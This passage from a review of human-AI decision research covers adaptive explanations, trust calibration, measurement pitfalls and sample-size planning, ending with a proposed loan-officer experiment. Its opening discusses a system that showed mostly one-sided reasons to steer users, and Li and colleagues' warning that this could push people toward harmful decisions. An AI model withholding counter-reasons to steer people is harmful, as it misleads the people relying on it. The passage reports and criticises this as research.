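The chosen analyses were mostly one-sided. For income, 64% of the analyses supported the model's recommendation when the target decision matched it, but only 11% did when the two differed. In effect, the system generated a second recommendation and showed people reasons that would lead them towards it. Some or all of the improvement may therefore come from the quality of that second recommendation. People might have done just as well if they had simply seen it, but the experiment had no group that did.

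Li and colleagues warn that the same method could push people towards harmful decisions, such as treating a particular group of defendants more harshly. Even if the method is used with good intentions, an officer who reads three reasons to doubt a refusal would not know that the system had left out the reasons to accept it.

### Responding to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) chose explanations according to how much the user trusted the AI at that moment. In their experiments, laypeople answered school science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, a participant gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. The participant then found out which answers were right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

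Doctors' trust predicted whether they then accepted the AI's diagnosis. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures cover only cases where the doctor had first chosen a different diagnosis from the AI's.

The adaptive system was therefore designed to counteract both extremes. If trust was 4 or lower, it gave reasons why the AI's answer could be right. If trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the answer could be wrong. Supporting explanations made people with low trust reject fewer correct answers, and counter-explanations made people with high trust accept fewer wrong ones. Final decisions also improved in both cases.

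Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, so that the researchers could control its accuracy and confidence. A further experiment used a real language model, with 30 people in each group. These are the results for science questions on which the person and the AI had first disagreed:

| | No explanation | Explanation adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
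| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested whether adapting was better than giving the same explanation every time. Constant supporting explanations made doctors' decisions less accurate overall, and constant counter-explanations helped less than occasional ones. These results support adaptation more directly than the quiz results do. But the significance tests compare adaptive explanations with no explanations, not with constant ones, and each group had only 20 or 30 people.

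The comparison at moments of low or high trust is also slightly unfair. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but an explanation can change how much a person trusts the AI on later problems. By the middle of the session, the low-trust people in one group may differ from those in the other.

Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Anyone who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, a forced 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people whose trust was low.

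A bank would struggle to use this system because it has to ask the officer for a trust rating after every file. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the history of answers instead, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings and often missed very low or very high trust. High trust is also sometimes justified. If the AI is much better than the officer at predicting defaults, giving reasons to doubt it could make the officer's decisions worse.

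### Fitting the explanation to the situation

An explanation can also change with what the system is doing. Kap (2022) tested this with a simulated search and rescue in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style to a Human Team*. Each of the 46 participants led a team from a computer while a robot explored a disaster site. The robot explained itself whenever it acted alone, gave advice or asked for advice.

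To find out which explanations suited each situation, Kap first asked 21 people to rank five kinds. Kap had planned to survey volunteers from British rescue teams, but none had responded after three weeks, so Kap opened the survey to people without experience. From the team leader's point of view, a feature-importance explanation came first in every situation. Using it everywhere would not have been adaptive, so Kap alternated it with the runner-up, which was a contrastive explanation when the robot acted alone and a statement of the robot's confidence when it gave or needed advice.

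The comparison group got explanations of randomly chosen kinds. These were the average results:

| | Random | Adaptive | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 5.32 | 0.016 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (1 to 7) | 5.07 | 5.87 | 0.046 |
| Understanding of the robot (1 to 7) | 5.33 | 5.99 | 0.006 |
| Times the leader followed advice | 6.17 | 4.70 | 0.038 |
| Survivors saved | 34.4% | 36.2% | 0.434 |

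People in the adaptive group trusted the robot more but followed its advice less often. Kap suggests that they understood the robot better and so made more informed choices. Their choices were not clearly better, however, because the two groups saved about the same share of survivors. The time limit made it impossible to save everyone, and a study with 46 participants is too small to rule out a modest improvement.

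The higher ratings are weak evidence that adaptation itself helped. The adaptive group saw only kinds of explanation that had ranked well in the survey, while the random group also saw less popular ones. Kap notes that consistency may also explain the greater trust, since the random group could get a different kind of explanation each time the same situation came up. Giving a feature-importance explanation in every situation would have been both popular and consistent, and Kap's survey suggests people might have liked it just as much.

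### Different support for different tasks

A designer could also choose the kind of support once for each task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, from April 2026, recommends this on the basis of three experiments with university students.

The first two studies used visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel from a grid of shapes. In the first, 27 students answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most. They could change their answer at each step. Alone, they solved 37.0% of the puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy but barely changed their confidence. The explanation then raised only their confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 (p = 0.010). It also didn't help them notice the AI's mistakes, since their accuracy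 on the puzzles the AI got wrong was 33.7% both before and after they saw the explanation.

Explanations don't always have this effect on confidence. In the fact-checking experiment that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints, people were about equally confident in their decisions whichever explanation they saw (p = 0.65).

The second puzzle experiment had 100 students in five groups. The AI was right about six of the ten puzzles. Students without the AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the four groups with its help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw the AI's probability for each possible answer solved the most. The other three saw a written explanation, a heatmap or only the AI's answer, and the differences among the four groups were not significant.

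The third experiment gave 80 students ten law questions, and the AI was again right about six. The expert-written explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The results were quite different from those for the puzzles:

| Support | Correct decisions | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
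| Language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability for each answer | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students made significantly better decisions with the language model's explanations than with any other support, and scored well above the 60% that the AI achieved alone. Unlike most explanations in this literature, these helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones. Students also rated them highest for understanding, clarity and trust, so in this case the most helpful explanations were also the best liked. Even with them, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

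The researchers suggest that written reasoning suits written questions better than visual puzzles, where students have to translate it back into shapes. Showing probabilities may have worked poorly on the law questions because the AI often gave wrong answers very high probabilities.

But the two tasks also used different AI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles, and the newer ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the law questions. The law explanations may have worked better because a more capable model wrote them. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the task from that of the model. They also analysed the tasks in separate experiments, so they never tested whether the effect of an explanation differed between the tasks.

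The paper also calculates how accurate the puzzle decisions would have been if a system had made some of them itself. The system would have accepted the AI's answer when its probability was far enough above the runner-up's, and otherwise kept the student's answer. This would have given 69.5% correct, compared with the 60.5% that the same students achieved when they made every decision. No one used this system, and students might have answered differently if they had known about it. But the result suggests that when the AI's confidence is informative, it can be more useful for deciding who should answer than for deciding what to explain.

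### Which signals improved decisions

The table compares the five adaptive systems, leaving out the April 2026 experiments because each participant in them got a fixed kind of support for each decision:

| Signal | Change in ratings | Change in reliance | Change in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence | Higher usefulness if an expert wrote the explanations (untested) | Less agreement on low-confidence cases | None significant |
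| Player's past results, with the AI's confidence | Not reported | Not reported | Higher quiz scores (untested) |
| Predicted reaction to each analysis | Not reported | Less overreliance | More accurate than with a random or importance-based order |
| User's reported trust | Used as the signal | Less overreliance and underreliance | More accurate when trust was low or high |
| Situation | More trust and satisfaction | Leaders followed less advice | None significant |

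The three systems that improved decisions all used information about the user, while the two that relied only on the AI's confidence or the situation did not improve them. This makes sense, because an officer who is about to accept a low-confidence prediction without thinking needs different help from one who is about to reject it. But the systems differ in too many other ways to show that information about the user was the reason. Two of the three also depended on feedback after every decision, and the third used a second opinion about the right answer.

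None of the five separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, so they don't test the rule that Zhu and colleagues propose.

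## What an experiment must do to test such guidance

Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports some form of human evaluation in 128 of 18,254 papers. Its keyword search may have missed some, and *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a review that found user studies in 22% of 312 papers. Testing whether explanations should vary takes more than an ordinary user study, because the experiment must measure decisions as well as opinions and include enough people to detect an interaction.

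### Why ratings can't replace decisions

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people prefer the explanations that help them decide. Participants saw photos of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time explained its answers with either four photos of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

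In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted what the AI would answer. This is a proxy task, an artificial exercise used in place of the real decision. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answers with both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the task.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI's answer | 62% | 38% |
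| Preferred by people judging the meals | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgments when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgments when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The preference reversed when people judged the meals themselves. They preferred explanations based on ingredients, but they caught significantly more of the AI's mistakes with explanations based on similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

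They suspect that the reversal comes from effort. People who have to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, so they prefer the easier kind. People who only judge the meal can skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. In a third study, 11 people thought aloud while judging meals, and 8 of them preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. Talking may have made them study the explanations as closely as people do in the proxy task, but 11 people are too few to be sure.

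Ratings could therefore show exactly the reversal the guidance depends on even as decisions got worse. Ratings are still the right way to measure explanation acceptability, which a bank may care about for its own sake.

Accuracy alone isn't enough either, since users also become more accurate by agreeing more often with a good model. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a more convincing result from an experiment in which non-experts inspected manufactured products. With explanations, they followed 95.2% of the accurate predictions, compared with 92.9% without, and overruled 79.1% of the wrong ones, compared with 65.8%. More agreement alone can't explain both changes, because it would have led them to overrule fewer wrong predictions.

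An experiment that compares certain and uncertain predictions should also count the wrong predictions people accepted as a share of the wrong predictions they saw. *OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) defines overreliance as the proportion of cases in which a person adopts a wrong prediction. If that means a proportion of all cases, overreliance will look lower wherever the model makes fewer mistakes, even if people accept every wrong prediction.

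### When nobody reads the explanation

If two explanations lead to the same decisions, they may be equally good, or people may not have read either. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and found that many participants had hardly looked at the explanations.

The analysis covers 283 people, who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and chose again. One group saw no explanation. The other groups saw how important each input was, shown as highlighting in the student's data, as a bar chart or as text.

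People spent less than five seconds on this second step in 44.8% of cases. That figure seems to include the group with nothing to read, so it overstates how often people ignored an explanation. Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation didn't follow the instruction. Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid it too well. It was also in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what everyone had already chosen.

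Whether the AI agrees with the user probably matters. Across all the cases, people took about half as long over the second choice when the AI agreed with them. When it disagreed, they switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. An explanation may therefore affect decisions only when the user and the AI disagree, in which case an average over all cases would understate the effect.

Longer reading didn't guarantee better judgment. People spent about four times as long with the text as with no explanation, and their odds of switching were 6.5 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 21.7). But participants with no experience of AI who read the text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. They apparently found the text persuasive but didn't learn from it which suggestions to trust.

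An experiment should therefore record how long each explanation is displayed, or where people look. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, acceptance stayed the same when explanations were shown. Eye tracking suggests this is unlikely to be because nobody looked at them, since the median share of viewing time spent on the advice and its explanations rose from 18.8% to 23.7% when there were explanations.

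Researchers should ask about the explanation only at the end, since asking during the task could make people read it more carefully, as thinking aloud may have done. They also shouldn't drop participants who didn't read the explanation. If more people skip text than skip a bar chart, dropping them would make the two groups no longer comparable.

### How many people it takes

The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. If that effect is 0.25 standard deviations, it equals roughly 12 percentage points for a single decision that people get right about 65% of the time. Studies usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level if the effect is real. The true effect must be 2.8 times its standard error to reach that power, as *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains.

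If each group has *n* people, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. Setting 0.25 equal to 2.8 × √(2/*n*) gives:

*n* = 2 × (2.8 / 0.25)² ≈ 250

An interaction is a difference of differences. For the claim about uncertainty it would be:

(counterfactual − feature importance, when outcomes are mixed) − (counterfactual − feature importance, when outcomes are clear)

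This contains four averages instead of two, and each adds its own noise, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Asking whether the interaction itself changes with the stakes involves eight averages, so the number becomes 8. If every person contributes to only one cell, the requirements are:

| Effect of 0.25 standard deviations | People per cell | Cells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two explanations | 250 | 2 | 500 |
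| Interaction with uncertainty | 500 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Interaction with uncertainty and stakes | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 |

The "16 times" in the title is for an interaction half as large as the average effect of the explanation. Halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it, so an interaction of 0.125 standard deviations would require 8,000 people, 16 times the 500 in the top row.

A full reversal is easier to detect. If counterfactuals lead by 0.25 when outcomes are mixed and trail by 0.25 when they are clear, the interaction is 0.5, which 125 people per cell are enough to detect. But to support the guidance, an experiment must show that each explanation does better where the guidance recommends it. For an 80% chance of confirming both advantages, it needs about 330 people per cell, or 1,320 in total. This is consistent with an estimate by Data Colada, a blog about research methods,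 that reversals may need 30% to 50% more people per cell than a simple difference.

Most studies are much smaller. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reports a median power of 18% to detect a typical interaction across 159 studies from influential psychology journals. In explainable AI, *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* cites a survey of 220 user studies, most of which gave no reason for their sample size.

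A sample can be too small for this purpose even if its size was planned. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a study planned for about 53 people per condition, based on an effect size of *f* = 0.25. With two equal groups, that is a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, twice the 0.25 used here, so it takes only a quarter as many people to detect.

Researchers can reduce the numbers by testing each person under several conditions. People differ in how generously they rate and how well they judge loans, and those differences cancel out when each person is compared with themselves. Lakens (2016), in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*, gives the formula for two conditions:

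people needed = people needed with separate groups × (1 − ρ) / 2

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores. If ρ is 0.5, the number of people needed in the top row of the table drops from 500 to 125. By the same reasoning, about 500 people who each experienced all eight combinations could replace the 8,000.

The risk is that one condition affects the next. Someone who has just read counterfactuals may keep asking what would change the decision, and therefore do better with feature importance afterwards. Suppose the true advantage of counterfactuals is 0.25, this habit adds 0.10 to later scores with feature importance, and nothing carries over in the opposite order. According to *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), the combined estimate is off by half the difference between the two carryover effects, so the estimate here would be 0.20.

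The usual statistical check for unequal carryover is weak. Liu and Zhang took data from an experiment with 453 people and subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of those who had seen the conditions in one particular order. The check didn't detect the change. They advise researchers to argue in advance that carryover should be about equal in both orders, and to report how large a difference in carryover would overturn their conclusion.

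### The missing experiment

A sensible compromise is to give each participant one kind of explanation throughout and vary the uncertainty of the prediction and the stakes of the decision from case to case, because loan officers also see both certain and uncertain predictions on the same day.

Participants would play loan officers and decide on real past applications with known outcomes. Ma and colleagues provide free software for such experiments, including a credit dataset of 102,209 records. The software's built-in explanations all show feature importance, so researchers would have to add counterfactual explanations.

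With that many records, they could find groups of similar applicants whose outcomes were nearly all the same, and others whose outcomes were mixed. They could then create a shortage of data by deleting most of the files in some groups before training the model. This is safer than relying only on uncertainty estimates, which can mistake a shortage of data for mixed outcomes. They should still calculate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately for every file, because a bank using the rule would have only the estimates. The experiment needs four types of file:

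| Similar files in the training data | Outcomes in the full data | Confidence shown | What should work best under Zhu and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Clear | About 90% | Feature importance |
| Many | Mixed | About 65% | Counterfactual |
| Few | Clear | About 65% | No explanation |
| Few | Mixed | About 55% | No explanation |

The two middle rows, for the woman with the roof and for the beekeeper, have the same confidence on purpose. If different explanations work best for them, the confidence number can't be the reason for the difference.

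The confidence shown also has to match how often the AI is right, unlike in the experiments where the AI was right half the time whatever number it showed. For each row of the table, researchers would check on separate files that predictions shown at 65% are right about 65% of the time. They would then pick the files participants see at random from a pool of several hundred, so that the confidence matches the accuracy on those files too and no result depends on a few unusual cases.

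There would be four groups:

- confidence only
- confidence and feature importance
- confidence and a counterfactual
- confidence and whatever the rule selects

All four groups would see the message about missing data when it applies, because otherwise the group with the rule would have information that the others lacked. The explanations should be about equally long and draw on the same inputs, and every counterfactual must change the model's prediction. The group with the rule is necessary because switching between kinds of explanation could itself confuse people, and the other three groups can't show whether it does.

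To vary the stakes within this one task, researchers could pair each file with another participant, who would receive 20 cents for a correct decision on some files and $10 on others. The officer's own bonus would stay the same, so only the other person's stakes would change. Paying out only one randomly chosen file per officer would keep the cost down, and any decision could still be the one that is paid.

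Each officer would decide 16 files, two for every combination of file type and stakes. They would make a first decision on each file, see the AI's prediction and decide again. Final decisions would measure accuracy, and changes of mind would measure acceptance of the predictions. However, a first decision can make people stubborn. Spillner and colleagues' participants were less likely to switch when they had spent longer on their first choice. At the end, officers would rate how useful, clear and complete the information was, separately for examples of each file type. The group without explanations would answer the same questions about the confidence number.

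If each person's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, a test of the interaction with uncertainty and stakes would need about 500 people per group. That correlation may be realistic for ratings. It is probably lower for correct decisions, because judging one applicant correctly is only weak evidence that a person will judge the next one correctly. At a correlation of 0.1, the test would need about 900 people per group, or 3,600 across four groups. *Explanation Navigator* paid participants $6.10 for a 15-minute session, and at that rate the experiment would cost about $22,000 before bonuses and fees.

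Even this might be too few to detect an effect on accuracy. When similar cases have different outcomes and the model is right 65% of the time, nobody can do much better with the same information. If people get 60% right without an explanation, even a perfect explanation could add only about five percentage points. It would help to ask officers to estimate the chance of repayment as well as make a decision, because a yes-or-no answer would not show a change in their estimate from 70% to 55%.

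### Which results would count for and against the guidance

To support the claim about uncertainty, the results should show that, where data are plentiful, counterfactuals lead to better decisions than feature importance for mixed outcomes and worse decisions for clear ones. Where data are scarce, people should do at least as well with the confidence number alone as with either explanation. The group with the rule should also do better than each of the other three groups. Otherwise, a bank could use the best single explanation for everyone.

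The stakes should affect the bank's choice of explanation only if the best kind of explanation differs between the 20-cent files and the $10 files. If officers merely took longer over the $10 files, or rated all the information higher there, the bank would have no reason to switch explanations.

The guidance would be called into question if one kind of explanation did best for every type of file, or if the differences between explanations were too small to matter. A non-significant interaction isn't enough to show that the differences are that small. The confidence interval has to exclude any benefit large enough to justify building a more complicated system, and researchers should set that threshold beforehand. They also need evidence that people read the explanations. If most explanations were on the screen for three seconds, the result would be inconclusive.

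The three measures could also give different results. If ratings reversed between clear and mixed outcomes but decisions didn't, the guidance would hold only for explanation acceptability. If counterfactuals made officers accept more predictions for mixed outcomes, whether right or wrong, they would be more persuasive without helping officers judge the applicant. Zhu and colleagues could count the ratings as a success because they hope for more acceptable explanations, but a bank that wants fewer bad loans could not.

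### Doctors, judges and loan applicants

Most of the 3,600 participants would be online workers with no lending experience. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) cites research in which novices depended heavily on AI advice while experts tended to dismiss it, even when this made their performance worse. An explanation that stops novices from accepting wrong predictions might not help a doctor whose usual mistake is rejecting correct ones.

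Testing professionals directly is difficult because there are few of them. With 16 participants, as in the nurse scheduling study, an experiment in which everyone uses both versions can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.7 standard deviations, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between each participant's two scores. In that study, a difference of this size would have meant accepting about one more suggestion out of six. A smaller study of loan officers could still check whether the main results are in the same direction.

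The task would also leave out much of what doctors and judges do. A doctor can order another test or ask the patient a question, and remains responsible for the patient afterwards. A judge's decision can be lawful and fair even if the defendant later reoffends, so there may be no outcome that makes it correct. The stakes would also be much lower, since a $10 payment to a stranger matters far less than a prison sentence. Lai and colleagues warn that results from artificial tasks may not generalise to real applications.

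The experiment would use online volunteers who imagine being refused a loan, and they are a weak substitute for real applicants. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation, since its participants were not real patients and faced no real consequences. To find out whether refused applicants would find a counterfactual acceptable, a bank would have to randomly assign different explanations to real applicants it had refused, then ask what they thought and see whether they applied again.
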